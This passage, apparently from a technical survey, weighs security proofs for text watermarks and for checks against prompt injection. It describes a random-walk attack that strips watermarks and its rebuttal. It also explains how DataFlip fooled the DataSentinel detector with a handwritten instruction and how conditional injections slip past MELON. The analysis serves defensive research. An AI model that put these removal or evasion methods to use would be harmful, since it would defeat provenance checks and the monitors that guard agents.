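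One version of the scheme can also recover the original wording from an edited copy, so a reader could see that someone had added a "not" or changed a name. Other watermark detectors can't show this. But the proof covers only substitutions, and an inserted word can shift every later block out of position. The scheme tolerates a fixed share of substitutions when the detection key is secret, but that share shrinks as blocks grow when the key is public. The guarantee against forgery doesn't cover the last block. Lin and colleagues report no implementation.

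*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a robust public watermark exists if its components exist. The hardest component to build is a short summary of the content that stays the same after harmless edits but that an attacker can't match with different content. As of October 2026, Milis and colleagues knew of no cryptographic watermark that was robust, fast and publicly checkable at once. They don't claim that their own split-key watermark is unforgeable.

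### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

All these proofs limit how much the attacker may change. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, removed that limit and proved that an attacker can erase any watermark without lowering quality, even if the key stays secret. They made two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
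- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

The attacker changes a few words at a time and keeps each change only if the quality doesn't fall. After enough steps, the result is practically independent of the starting text and therefore of the key. A watermark detector rarely flags text that is independent of its key, so it will almost certainly miss the result. The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of a chatbot needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

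Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but a provider can't watermark such an answer either. They tested the attack on three text watermarks with Llama-2-7B. The attack lowered the red-green watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, below the threshold that would flag 5% of ordinary texts. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

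*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) challenged both assumptions. The researchers changed each text up to 1,000 times, then asked language models which of two originals it came from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the texts had not become independent of their starting points. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, and only about 10% once people had checked the quality.

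These results are good evidence that the random walk is inefficient, but weaker evidence that watermarks are hard to remove. A story can keep a recognisable plot long after its watermark has gone, so an attacker doesn't need the text to become fully independent of the original. Ordinary rephrasing is also faster and, as Milis and colleagues found, usually works. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. An attacker who has an equally good unwatermarked model can ask it for a new answer instead.

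*CLUE-MARK* (2024) gives a related proof that a watermark can't survive every quality-preserving change if it is also undetectable, reliably found in marked images and rarely found in others. Neither result contradicts the proofs for pseudorandom codes, which guarantee detection only within a stated amount of editing. The two results also don't rule out protection against forgery, since erasing a signature is much easier than creating a valid one.

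### Why language-model checks lack such proofs

These security proofs need an exact description of how the system treats every possible input. Cryptographic proofs also need a link between a successful attack and a computationally hard problem. Checks that rely on a language model following instructions have neither. A security proof for DataSentinel would have to bound its error rate over every text an attacker could write, and nobody knows how to do that for a model with billions of learned parameters. Misleading the model also isn't known to require solving a hard problem, and DataFlip did it with a handwritten instruction.

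Hassidim and colleagues' method of running many copies wouldn't help. The same instruction works with most keys, so most of the copies, and therefore their median, would be wrong.

Some of these checks have proofs, but the proofs assume conditions that the attacker is trying to prevent. For example, MELON's inequality for several neutral tasks is mathematically correct but does not guarantee protection against conditional injections.

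A proof can cover a program that checks the model's actions from outside. To add a step to the signed list in NCS, an attacker has to forge a signature or find two blocks with the same hash. This holds whatever the model reads, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the checking program.
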